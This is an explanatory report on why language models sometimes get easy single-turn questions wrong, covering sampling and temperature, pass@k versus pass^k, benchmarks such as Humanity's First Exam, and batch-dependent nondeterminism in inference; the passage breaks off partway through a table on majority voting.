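# Reliability failures of language models in single-turn prompting and how to test for them

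## What counts as a reliability failure in a single prompt?

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. A reliability failure is a wrong answer to a question that lies within the model's ability. The strongest models now help solve research problems in mathematics, yet they occasionally get wrong a question that most adults would answer at once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of elementary tasks, contrasts such failures with gold-medal performance at the ICPC World Finals, a university programming contest. Researchers look for these errors by asking a model the same question many times, or in slightly different words, and counting how often it answers correctly.

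A simple prompt might ask, "Eggs come in boxes of six. Nadia needs 20 eggs. How many boxes must she buy?" The answer is four, because three boxes hold only 18 eggs. A model that divides 20 by six and rounds down would answer three.

### How a model produces an answer

A model works on text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it samples one, meaning it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text, and the process repeats until the model generates an end marker or reaches a limit. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, stopped an early code-writing model at strings such as the start of a new function definition, because it would otherwise go on to write functions nobody had requested.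 A run is one complete answer produced this way. Papers also call it a sample, trial, pass or rollout.

Suppose the reply about the eggs has reached the words "Nadia must buy", and the next token is "four" with probability 0.9 and "three" with probability 0.1. With the same model and the same question, nine runs in ten will then be right and one will be wrong.

Temperature is a number that sharpens or flattens these probabilities before the draw. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature, then converts the scores into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1. At 0.5, the probability of "four" rises to about 0.99, and at 2 it falls to 0.75. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of drawing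 the most likely token approaches 1. This makes the answer more consistent, but not necessarily correct. If "three" had started with a probability of 0.55, a temperature near zero would produce the wrong answer on practically every run.

Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature depends on the tester's goal. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 when a single sample had to be right and 0.8 when one success in a hundred samples was enough, since variety helps only in the second case. Users of many current models no longer have this choice. The model card in AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* requires temperature to be 1.0 or left unset, and Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends 1.0, warning that lower values may cause looping or worse results on complex reasoning. Testers of such models have to accept the randomness and measure it by running each prompt many times.

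Most leading models also generate intermediate text before they reply. OpenAI calls the units of this text reasoning tokens and says a response may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. Users pay for these tokens but don't see them. On the egg question, this text might include the check that three boxes make 18, which is too few, and a reply generated after that line is far more likely to be "four". A setting called reasoning effort controls how much of this text a model generates. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" to "max", but not every model accepts every level. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, rejects "none". Google calls its version thinking level, and *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) introduced it as a control on the maximum depth of reasoning.

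Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* describes the effort setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", so two runs at the same level can differ in length. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Claude Fable 5.2 to high. Even within one company's models, the same label can produce different amounts of reasoning, as "high" does on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. A reliability figure therefore means little unless the effort level is reported with it, and two models tested at "high" may not have done the same amount of reasoning.

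### One message, one answer

A single-turn prompt is one self-contained message that the model answers once. The model gets no follow-up such as "are you sure?", no calculator or web search, and no software that feeds its output back for another attempt. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes such a test as "a prompt, a response, and grading logic". An agent, by contrast, is a model that software runs in a loop, with tools, over many steps.

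Testers use single prompts because they make errors easier to attribute. Kelly and colleagues kept to single-turn tasks so that their results would reflect the model and not external tools or agent software. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran one Claude model on the same programming tasks with the same agent software and changed only the computing resources available to it. The success rate differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the least and the most resources. Some programs ran out of memory before the agent had written any of its solution. This can't happen with the egg question, where the tester grades only the model's reply.

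A single-turn score describes the model on its own and can understate what the same model achieves with tools. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a paper on finding the causes of faults, compared a one-shot prompt with two agents over three passes. The one-shot prompt never solved 26% of the cases, while the agents never solved 14% to 16%.

A single visible answer also doesn't always come from one ordinary pass through the model. OpenAI offers a "pro" mode that does additional model work on the final answer, independently of the effort level. To make fair comparisons, testers have to record the mode as well.

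### Capability and reliability

Capability is whether a model can give the right answer at all, and reliability is how consistently it does so across repeated runs and equivalent prompts. Kelly and colleagues refer to a capability ceiling and a reliability floor. Anthropic's guide to evaluations draws a similar distinction, explaining that once a system has largely mastered a test, the question changes from "Can we do this at all?" to "Can we still do this reliably?"

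Three measures quantify the difference. In each, p is the chance that one run on a given prompt is correct, and runs are assumed to be independent. The last column gives the values for the egg question with p = 0.9 and four runs.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula for one prompt | Egg question, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | average share of single runs that are correct | p | 90% |
| pass@k | chance that at least one of k runs is correct | 1 − (1 − p)^k | 99.99% |
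| pass^k | chance that all k runs are correct | p^k | about 66% |

So the same model looks almost perfect or rather poor on the same question, depending on the measure. The reliability gap is the difference between what the model gets right at least once and what it gets right every time, here about 34 percentage points.

Each measure suits a different use. Chen and colleagues reported pass@k for program writing, where automatic tests can pick the working program out of a hundred attempts and failed attempts waste only computing time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service, where a company needs the same request to succeed every time. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses pass@3 to measure capability, pass@1 to measure expected performance on a single run, and pass^3 to measure reliability.

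The formulas hold for one prompt. Over a whole benchmark, a tester cannot raise the average pass@1 to the power k to get pass^k, because prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose two models each score 90% on ten questions. The first gets nine questions right every time and the tenth wrong every time, so its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 90%. The second has a 10% chance of error on every question, so its pass@4 is 99.99% and its pass^4 is about 66%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticizes accuracy in general because it cannot distinguish a system that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

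Real models fall between these extremes. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports results over eight independent runs of each model. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of single runs. If it had a 69% chance of passing every task, it would have passed all eight runs on about 5% of tasks and at least one run on nearly all of them. It actually passed all eight on 44% of tasks and none on 13%, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. Rankings can also depend on the measure. GPT-5.6 Terra beat Gemini 3.8 Flash on single runs, 40% to 28%, but passed all eight runs on only 7% of tasks, compared with 18% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

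A better model may improve consistency much more than it increases the share of cases solved at least once. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, replacing OpenAI's Luna with its stronger Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 points, but cut the share solved on some passes and missed on others from 32–36% to 7–8%. With Luna, three passes of one agent over the same cases scored 62%, 69% and 76%. With a spread that wide, a comparison between two methods could be reversed if the tester stopped after one pass.

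### Three patterns of error

A systematic error is a wrong answer that recurs on nearly every run of a prompt, as when a model replies "three" to the egg question in 99 runs out of 100. An intermittent error appears on only some runs, as when the model replies "four" nine times and "three" once.

The distinction has a statistical counterpart in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which splits a model's error into two parts, error = bias² + variance. Bias is the tendency towards one particular wrong answer, and variance is how much the answers differ between runs. The paper defines error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when the model's errors are perfectly consistent, to 1, when every error is inconsistent. Most of the experiments estimated bias and variance from at least 30 samples per question.

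How a user can deal with an error depends on which part is larger. If each run is right 90% of the time, the majority answer of three runs is right about 97% of the time. If the model answers "three" every time, the majority is also wrong, and the agreement between runs gives a false impression of certainty. Hägele and colleagues found that within Qwen3, a family of open models, errors on easy questions became more consistent as the models grew, while errors on the hardest questions became less consistent or did not change. This result comes from one family of models with at most 32 billion parameters, tested on multiple-choice questions, so it is weak evidence about the largest current systems. But it suggests that repetition alone may miss many of the errors that remain on easy tasks.

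Other errors depend on wording. Suppose the model always answers the original egg question correctly, but always replies "three" to "How many six-egg boxes does Nadia have to buy to get 20 eggs?" Someone who tested only the new wording would record a systematic error and might conclude that the model cannot do the arithmetic, while someone who tested only the original would record no error. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) isolates this effect by removing the randomness of sampling and comparing a model's answers to paraphrases, and it describes the result as complementary to repeated sampling of one prompt. An error can belong to both kinds, as when a model fails on half its runs with one wording and on none with another.

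For this reason, testers often write a prompt family, which is a seed prompt and close variants that test the same skill. A family for the egg question could include the paraphrase above and a version where Nadia needs 26 eggs and the right answer is five. Performing consistently across the family is harder than performing consistently on the seed, and it is closer to what users mean when they say a model can do something.

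### What falls outside

Server outages do not count as reliability failures. Kelly and colleagues use "reliability" to mean consistently correct output, not the stability of the service that delivers it. Cut-off replies are harder to classify. OpenAI warns that a model can use up its token limit on reasoning before it produces any visible answer. If the tester set that limit too low, the blank reply is a problem with the test setup rather than a wrong answer.

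Deliberate attacks, in which people search for inputs that make a model misbehave, are a separate subject. Rabanser and colleagues likewise limit reliability to natural variation and incidental faults. Reliability in this sense covers how a model handles an awkwardly phrased question from an ordinary user, but not how it handles a message written to trick it.

Questions beyond a model's ability are also excluded, but these are harder to identify, because a model that lacks a skill and a model with a systematic error both score zero on a prompt. Testing close variants of the prompt helps distinguish the two. If the model fails the 20-egg question on every run but solves the 26-egg version, it has the skill and the failure is one of reliability. If it fails every variant, it probably lacks the ability, even if the task seems easy to people. The tester should reread the question before reaching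 either conclusion. According to Anthropic's guide, a pass rate of zero over many trials of a leading model most often means that the task itself is broken.

### Why a rare error matters

A 1% error rate on an easy task is usually tolerable when a model is used as an assistant, because a person reads the answer before acting on it. Rabanser and colleagues observe that a system that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts on its own. If a business sends 10,000 egg orders a day through a model with a 1% error rate, about 100 will be wrong, with nothing to distinguish them from the correct ones. Checking all 10,000 by hand would undo much of the saving.

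A short trial may not reveal the problem. If each run has a 1% chance of error, 50 test runs have about a 60% chance of all coming out right. A systematic error is easier to plan around once someone has found it, because the business can send that kind of order to a person.

How rare an error has to be depends on how much harm it does. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the same research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider the objection that unpredictable failures stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. They reply that high-stakes autonomous work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, a threshold based on their judgement rather than a measurement, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it. A lower accuracy could be enough for a low-stakes task such as ordering eggs.

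## Which easy tasks do current models still get wrong?

Leading models now make most of their elementary mistakes on pictures, where they miscount objects or misjudge where something is, but they also sometimes get text-only questions wrong. The most detailed evidence comes from Humanity's First Exam, the Google DeepMind benchmark that Kelly and colleagues released on November 24, 2026. It has 544 short prompts, 316 with an image and 228 in text alone, chosen because almost anyone can answer them. The five best models get only 96% to 98% of single answers right.

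### How the questions were chosen

Kelly and colleagues started from posts on X and Reddit in which people shared a new model's silliest mistakes. The widely shared mistakes fell into five areas: logical reasoning, visual perception, basic arithmetic and counting, following constraints, and questions with a false premise. The researchers left out image generation because they wanted text answers that a grader could mark objectively.

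They then assembled a pilot set of 500 prompts from social media, public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams. The five areas turned out to be too broad, because a single prompt often tested several skills. For example, a model that miscounts the red cars to the left of a tree may have missed a car, mistaken a color or confused left with right, and the wrong answer isn't enough to tell which. The researchers therefore labeled each pilot prompt by the skills it needed and grouped the labels into 23 narrower categories.

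For the exam itself they wrote new prompts, which no model could have met in its training data. Each of these seeds had to pass three checks:

- It had to test one skill only.
- At least one model on a panel of five had to get it wrong at least once in four runs. The panel, used in May and June 2026, consisted of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7) and two from Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite).
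- Reviewers had to agree that the task was easy to explain, that people could solve it without expertise, and that a leading model's failure on it would look absurd.

Kelly and colleagues call the last check "virality criteria" because it selects the kind of mistake that people share online. In all, 321 seeds passed.

The finished exam contains 136 prompt families in 20 of the 23 categories. According to Faisal's (2026) news report on the launch, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has a seed and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Four people tried the seeds, and at least three answered each seed in the final set correctly.

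Constraint satisfaction, which includes instructions to avoid a word or follow a format, is the largest category, with 13 families. Rule-based work with symbols has eight, commonsense physics four, arithmetic three, and cause and effect two. Analogical reasoning has none. A seed qualified only if a model failed on it, so the low arithmetic count may mean that the panel seldom got simple sums wrong, although the other checks could also have removed some arithmetic seeds. The eight prompts on cause and effect are too few to support a conclusion about that skill.

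The egg question from the previous section would probably not have been included in the exam. If all five panel models had answered "four" in all four runs, the researchers would have discarded it as already solved, even if a model would still get it wrong once in a thousand runs.

### Two prompts from the exam

One public prompt comes with a picture of a neon sign. The model has to list the color of the third letter of each word, in order, with semicolons between them. The correct answer is green; yellow; white; blue; blue.

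To answer correctly, a model has to read five words, find the third letter in each, identify that letter's color and list the colors in order. A mistake at any step makes the whole answer wrong. If a model identified each color correctly 98% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all five right only about 90% of the time. A small weakness in perception can therefore cause a noticeable error rate when the answer has several parts.

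Kelly and colleagues classify this prompt as color identification. That doesn't quite fit their rule of one skill per seed, since the model must also read the words and count letters. Wrong answers can still help diagnose the failure. A model that gives the color of the second letter has probably miscounted the letters, while one that gives a color found nowhere on the sign has a problem processing the image.

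The other example is a counting task. The picture shows several coffee mugs, and the question is how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four. A model has to work out which mugs are at the front, check each one for steam and count those without any. Steam is faint and has no clear outline, so a model can overlook it. A reply of "five" could result from that, from including a mug in the background or from miscounting. A model could also see everything correctly but miss the negation in the question and count the steaming mugs instead.

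Several models from different companies fail these two prompts. Neither requires specialist knowledge, and a person who made a mistake could usually find it by rechecking.

### Scores for 18 models

Each model answered each prompt six times, for a total of 3,264 answers per model, with no web search, no code and no system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message). Faisal reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of them right, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol with 97.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 96.8%. Astra therefore got about 72 answers wrong.

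The exam's main measure, family pass^4, is much stricter. To pass a family, a model has to answer all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, or 16 correct answers in total. The top five models average 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 92.4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's flagship, scores 80.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is below the top five with 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scores 18.6%. Gemini 4 Neon finished ahead of Carbon, so a company's flagship is not necessarily its most dependable model for simple questions.

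Astra, the best model, fails about one in thirteen families, each of which takes 16 correct answers to pass. Its error rate for single answers is about one in 45. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, misread the family rate as the rate for single questions, writing that the best model still gets roughly one in thirteen easy questions wrong. Astra's errors cluster in particular families, since its family score would have been about 70% if the same number of errors had been spread evenly over the exam.

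Lack of ability explains very few of these failures. On family pass@4, where one success in four tries is enough, the top five models all score 100%. Even the weakest model, which scored 18.6% on the strict measure, reached at least 98.5% on family pass@4. It can do nearly all of these tasks, but it completes fewer than a fifth of the families without a mistake. Kelly and colleagues report reliability gaps between the two scores of 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, with Astra's the smallest.

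### Mistakes about pictures

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) gives the two largest error types from their report, and the other rows below are calculated by subtraction.

| Type of error | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Misjudging a position, direction or path in an image | 31% |
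| Miscounting distinct objects in an image | 23% |
| Other errors of visual perception | 19% |
| Errors that are not visual | 27% |

Images accompany 58% of the exam's prompts, but that explains only part of the imbalance in wrong answers. On average, a prompt with an image produced about twice as many wrong answers as a prompt without one. The shares describe the tested models as a group and may differ for any single model.

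The way models take in images may explain these errors. Companies publish little about their latest systems, but in the usual design, software cuts the picture into small squares and converts each square into a list of numbers, which the model processes together with the words of the question. A wisp of steam that covers a few pixels may hardly change the numbers for its square. Counting is difficult because one mug may extend over many squares, and two overlapping mugs may share some, so the model has to work out which squares belong to the same object before it can count. Following a path requires connecting many squares in the right order.

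This would also help explain why Kelly and colleagues found that additional reasoning improves results on visual tasks far less than on text and symbolic ones. If the model misses the steam above one mug, it can list the mugs carefully, check its addition and still get the wrong total. The extra text only helps when the model can use it to correct the original mistake.

So a higher effort setting is probably a poor use of money for someone who uses a model to count stock in photographs. A sharper photograph or a separate close-up of each shelf seems more likely to help, though the exam did not test either.

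### Mistakes about letters and symbols

Text tasks give a model more opportunity to correct itself. For example, a model asked how many times the letter "r" appears in "cranberry" may receive the word as two tokens, such as "cran" and "berry", which don't show their individual letters. To answer at once, the model has to rely on what it learned in training about how each token is spelled. If it first writes the word out as c, r, a, n, b, e, r, r, y, each letter becomes a separate piece of text, and the model can count the three r's.

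The exam's symbol category covers a related difficulty, in which the model has to follow a rule and ignore what the symbols normally mean. For example, if "stop" means add one and "go" means subtract one, then starting from three, the sequence stop, stop, go gives four. The arithmetic is trivial, but the words' usual meanings conflict with the rule. A model that writes down the running total after each step (four, five, four) is less likely to make a mistake than one that answers immediately.

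Rojas notes that scores on the exam shift with the amount of computing a model uses for each answer, so the rankings could change when companies adjust their settings. A model tested at low effort may look unreliable at letter counting only because it lacked the computing to spell out the word.

### A second test of visual errors

*Humanity's Sixth Sense*, an exam released in October 2026 by the AI company Elorian and the data company Scale AI, tests what people infer from a scene at a glance. A model usually has to report something plainly visible. Tasks include judging whether a car would fit between two parked ones and working out a beaker's hidden label from the regular sequence of numbers on its neighbors. Earlier visual benchmarks mostly focused on academic problems or narrow skills such as tracking an object, according to *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026).

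Models answer in their own words, so they cannot guess the right option from a multiple-choice list. Graders then compare each answer with a rubric, a list of separate points that human annotators prepared for the question.

Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes four examples in which GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer on all three attempts.

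| Picture and question | Expected answer | Answer from all three models |
|---|---|---|
| Shelves of law journals: would two more white books fit? | Yes, in the gaps already there | No, too little space |
| Painting of a mountain track: from which side did the traveler with two dogs enter the frame? | The bottom edge | The lower-left side |
| Horses pulling ploughs: are the chains bearing the plough's weight? | Yes, they are taut | No, they hang slack |
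| Small aircraft in a hangar: are the people around it visitors or crew? | Crew, because the access panels are open | Visitors |

These errors are systematic. Models from three companies gave nine wrong answers out of nine on each picture, so neither a second attempt nor a vote among the models would have helped. On Humanity's First Exam, by contrast, the top models failed only intermittently, solving every family at least once in four tries.

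Elorian selected its examples for display, so they don't show how common such shared errors are. Some of its answer keys are also more convincing than others. A chain is either taut or slack, and a model that gets this wrong has misread the picture. The model's answer about the traveler is less clearly wrong, since "the lower-left side" is not far from "the bottom edge", and a more generous grader might have accepted it. To answer the aircraft question, a model has to notice one clue and give it more weight than the general impression of people standing around a plane. Tasks like these involve more judgement than counting mugs, which may explain some of the disagreement between models and annotators.

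### What the error rates leave open

Humanity's First Exam is the result of a search for failures, so its error rates do not estimate how often models get ordinary questions wrong. In the panel check, five models ran each candidate prompt four times, and the prompt passed if at least one of the 20 runs produced an error. A prompt with a 1% chance of error per run would pass about 18% of the time, while one with a 10% chance would pass about 88% of the time. Prompts that regularly cause errors were therefore much more likely to be included.

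Astra's 2.2% error rate is probably higher than a business would see on its own simple questions, but it might be too low for longer or messier requests, because the exam's prompts are short and self-contained. The exam also contains far more pictures than many businesses send to a model, so the overall score could mislead a company that processes only text. The results for text prompts would be more useful to that company.

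The panel may also have influenced the ranking, because it included two Google models and two from Anthropic but only one from OpenAI. If a weakness appeared in 10% of runs and only in one company's models, the panel had a 57% chance of catching it for Google or Anthropic, with eight runs each, but a 34% chance for OpenAI, with four. The exam may therefore contain fewer of the tasks that OpenAI's models in particular get wrong, and those models took the top two places. It is unclear how much difference this made, and the newer models do not necessarily share their predecessors' weaknesses.

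One error by any panel model was enough to include a seed, even if that model was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from Google's cheapest and fastest tier. Some seeds may therefore never have been difficult for the larger models. That could be one reason the leading models now answer so many of them correctly, alongside real improvement since the spring.

The human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal. This figure is not comparable with Astra's 92.4%, which requires 16 correct answers in a family rather than one. The closest equivalent is Astra's pass@1 score of 97.8%. The leading models thus made fewer mistakes per answer than the raters did, on questions chosen because they were easy for people and had caused at least one model error.

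A seed could enter the exam even if one of the four raters got it wrong, so "easy" here means that most people get the answer right, allowing for the occasional careless slip. The ratings also don't establish how consistent people are. To measure that, the researchers would have to give the same person all four variants several times, and by the second round the person would remember the answers. The exam supports the claim that models sometimes fail at tasks most people can do, but not the claim that people are more accurate on those tasks.

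Outsiders can inspect only 112 of the prompts. Rojas explains that the other 432 are private so that companies cannot train their models on the answers. This makes errors in the answer key harder to find, and a single faulty prompt could make every model fail a family, lowering its score by 0.7 percentage points. The perfect scores on family pass@4 are evidence against wrong answers in the key, because a model would rarely match one. They are weaker evidence against ambiguous prompts. If a mug stands halfway between the front and the back of the picture, a model might include it on one run and leave it out on the next, and the exam would count this as unreliability.

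Google plans to keep the questions current. Through December 15, 2026, a public competition on Kaggle, its platform for data science contests, offers $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that leading models still get wrong. This should help the exam stay difficult as models improve. But any new questions will also have been chosen because models fail them, so a lower score on a later edition would not necessarily mean that models had become worse.

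### What has changed since 2024

Researchers had documented this problem in earlier models. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., *Nature*, 2024) tested the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks ranging from very easy to very hard, including addition, anagrams, geography and science questions. The models did better on questions that people found easier, and larger models gave more correct answers overall. But even the largest models made errors at every level of difficulty. Newer models also avoided fewer questions, and often gave a plausible wrong answer where an earlier model would have given none.

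Those models mostly answered without reasoning at length first. Today's leading models can spell out a word or check a sum before they reply, which has helped most with the kind of text tasks Zhou and colleagues used. Humanity's First Exam uses questions chosen for their record of causing errors, yet the best models now get at least 96% of single answers right. Most of the remaining mistakes involve pictures, which the 2024 study did not cover.

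It is still unknown whether there is now a range of easy tasks on which a model never fails. Humanity's First Exam cannot settle this because it excludes the prompts that looked safest. Even those prompts had only 20 correct runs each, and a model with a 10% error rate on a prompt would still get it right 20 times in a row about one time in eight. Showing that a model is reliable on simple sums would require many hundreds of repeat runs on the sums it appears to have mastered.

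## Why can the same prompt get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time?

The main cause is that the model draws each token at random and then continues from the text that includes it, so one different token can change the rest of the answer. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the answers often still differ because the server's arithmetic varies slightly with the number of requests it is handling. A chatbot's answer can also change because the company updated the product or a web search returned different pages.

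### How an early choice affects the answer

Most random draws are harmless. Whether a reply begins "Nadia needs" or "She needs" makes no difference to the number of boxes. But a few draws determine which method the model uses, and some methods are more likely to lead to a wrong answer.

Suppose a model approaches the egg question in one of two ways. In 70% of runs it counts up in sixes (6, 12, 18, 24) and gets the right answer 99% of the time. In the other 30% it divides 20 by six, writes "3.33", and wrongly rounds down in 30% of those runs. About 90% of all runs are correct, and about 93% of the wrong answers come from runs that started with division. Once the text contains "3.33, so about 3 boxes", the final answer is likely to be "three", because the model predicts each new token from everything before it.

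Long reasoning gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If an answer takes 20 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of a mistake, and the model corrects none of them, about 82% of runs will be right. If the model corrects half of its mistakes, for example by noticing that three boxes of six hold only 18 eggs, the figure rises to about 90%.

Hägele and colleagues similarly argue that, in models generally, variance usually builds up over a sequence of steps unless something corrects it. They also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models continued from their own earlier output, a growing share of their error came from variance. This task has little in common with an everyday question, but it shows the effect of building on earlier output when the right path is known exactly.

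### Why temperature zero is not enough

On most commercial services, the same prompt doesn't always produce the same text, even at temperature zero. The software always takes the token with the highest score at that setting, so the text should be identical every time.

Parallel processing usually doesn't explain the different answers in the way many programmers thought. GPUs, the chips that run most models, do many calculations at once. If a GPU added up the results in whatever order they finished, rounding could change the total from one run to the next. The AI company Thinking Machines tested this explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) by multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was identical down to the last bit. As the programmer Willison (2025) highlighted, this is because the calculations a model performs to produce a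 token usually don't include the operation that adds numbers in order of arrival.

The variation comes from other users. It reaches the answer in five steps:

1. The server collects requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together as a batch, because this is faster than handling them one by one. The size of the batch depends on how busy the service is.
2. To score each possible token, the chip has to add up long lists of numbers. With a large batch, there are enough separate sums to keep the whole chip busy. With a small one, the software may split a single sum into blocks, add up each block separately and then combine the subtotals.
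3. The chip stores only a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the grouping can change the total.
4. The small difference carries through the later calculations and slightly changes the tokens' final scores. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one comes first.
5. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the text may diverge.

Rounding to three digits makes the third step easy to see. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives the same result. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A forum summary with the same title, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, has a more extreme example, in which adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0 instead of 0.1.

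On the egg question, suppose "three" scores 12.50 while "four" scores 12.51 in one batch and 12.49 in another. At temperature zero, the first user gets the right answer, "four", and the second gets "three", even though both sent the same prompt. Thinking Machines notes that the server can still count as deterministic, since the same set of requests would produce the same output. But a single user can't control what everyone else sends.

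To measure the effect, the company sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 runs began giving the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so the experiment shows how easily wording diverges, but not how often a server's arithmetic turns a right answer into a wrong one.

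The remedy is to make the software group each sum the same way whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 runs produced the same text. The software runs more slowly, however, because it can no longer choose the fastest grouping for each batch. In a separate test with a smaller model, the run time rose by about 60%, from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version built into SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. This version slowed most workloads by 25% to 45%, about 34% on average.

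Making a model's output repeatable is worth the drawbacks for a researcher who needs to reproduce an experiment exactly. It does little for someone who wants correct answers, because it can turn an occasional error into one that happens every time.

The effect also matters much less at a temperature of 1, which some leading models now require. If "four" has a 90% chance, changing its score by 0.01 shifts that chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so nearly all of the variation at that token comes from the random draw.

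### Bias and variance

The first section introduced the split of a model's error into bias² and variance. For a prompt with one right answer, the arithmetic is simple. Count a correct run as 1 and a wrong run as 0, and let p be the share of runs that are correct. The target is 1 and the model's average is p, so the bias is 1 − p. The variance of a quantity that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise is p(1 − p). Together they make up the whole error rate:

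1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

If the model answers the egg question correctly in 90% of runs, its error of 0.10 is the sum of 0.01 bias² and 0.09 variance. If it is right in 10% of runs, its error of 0.90 is the sum of 0.81 bias² and 0.09 variance. The same variance makes up 90% of the error in the first case and 10% in the second. With this scoring, the share of error due to variance on a single prompt always equals p, the probability of a correct answer.

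Hägele and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellowship program, mainly use a version that takes account of the probability a model assigns to each option:

average error = D(y ‖ f̄) + average of D(f̄ ‖ f)

Here y is the right answer, f is the set of probabilities from one run, and f̄ is an average of those sets over all runs. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term, bias², is the distance between the right answer and the model's average answer. The second, variance, is the typical distance between the average answer and a single run. Repeating the analysis with two other definitions gave the same overall pattern.

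### What happens as reasoning gets longer

The single-prompt tests used two sets of multiple-choice questions, GPQA on advanced science and MMLU on general knowledge. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. Companies have since released several newer generations of models, so these figures from 2025 models may not apply to the latest ones.

Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. This could be because models reason longer about harder questions. To separate length from difficulty, the researchers split the runs for each GPQA question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but the wrong answers in the longer runs agreed with one another less, so variance made up a substantially larger share of their error.

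When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved, and the share of error due to variance fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. These results don't support choosing a lower effort setting to get more consistent answers. A larger budget may give a model room to correct an earlier mistake, whereas an unusually long run at a fixed setting may be a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong, but the researchers did not test either explanation.

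Some of the measured variance came from the prompts, because on both question sets each run included a different random selection of example questions. A user who sends exactly the same message twice might therefore see less variation than these results suggest.

### What happens as models grow

Larger Qwen3 models make more consistent errors on easy questions but not on the hardest ones, because bias and variance fall at different rates as the models grow. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group and improved fastest on the hardest questions. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell quickly on easy questions and much more slowly on hard ones, where it became the main obstacle to further improvement. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy, and reasoning length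 predicted the share of error due to variance better than model size did.

The result for easy questions may occur because increasing a model's size removes occasional mistakes first. If a small model is right 90% of the time on 95 questions and never right on another five, variance accounts for about 59% of its error. If a larger model is right 99% of the time on the 95 questions and still always fails the other five, that share falls to about 16%. The larger model makes far fewer mistakes, but most of those that remain are systematic. Questions with a wrong answer key also make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

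### When a majority vote helps

Taking the most common answer from several runs can correct an intermittent error but not a systematic one, as the egg question showed. Two models could each score 95% on pass@1 over 100 prompts with different kinds of error. Model A might be right half the time on ten prompts and always right on the other 90, while Model B is always wrong on five and always right on the other 95.

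Voting can't help Model B. It can help Model A, which sometimes answers each of its difficult prompts correctly, depending on how its wrong answers are distributed. If its wrong runs all give the same answer, that answer is as likely as the right one, so the right one wins only half the time. If the wrong runs are spread over several answers, the right one has an advantage. The table assumes five wrong answers, each with a 10% chance, and breaks ties at random.

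| Runs in the vote | Model A, five different wrong answers | Model A, one repeated wrong answer | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
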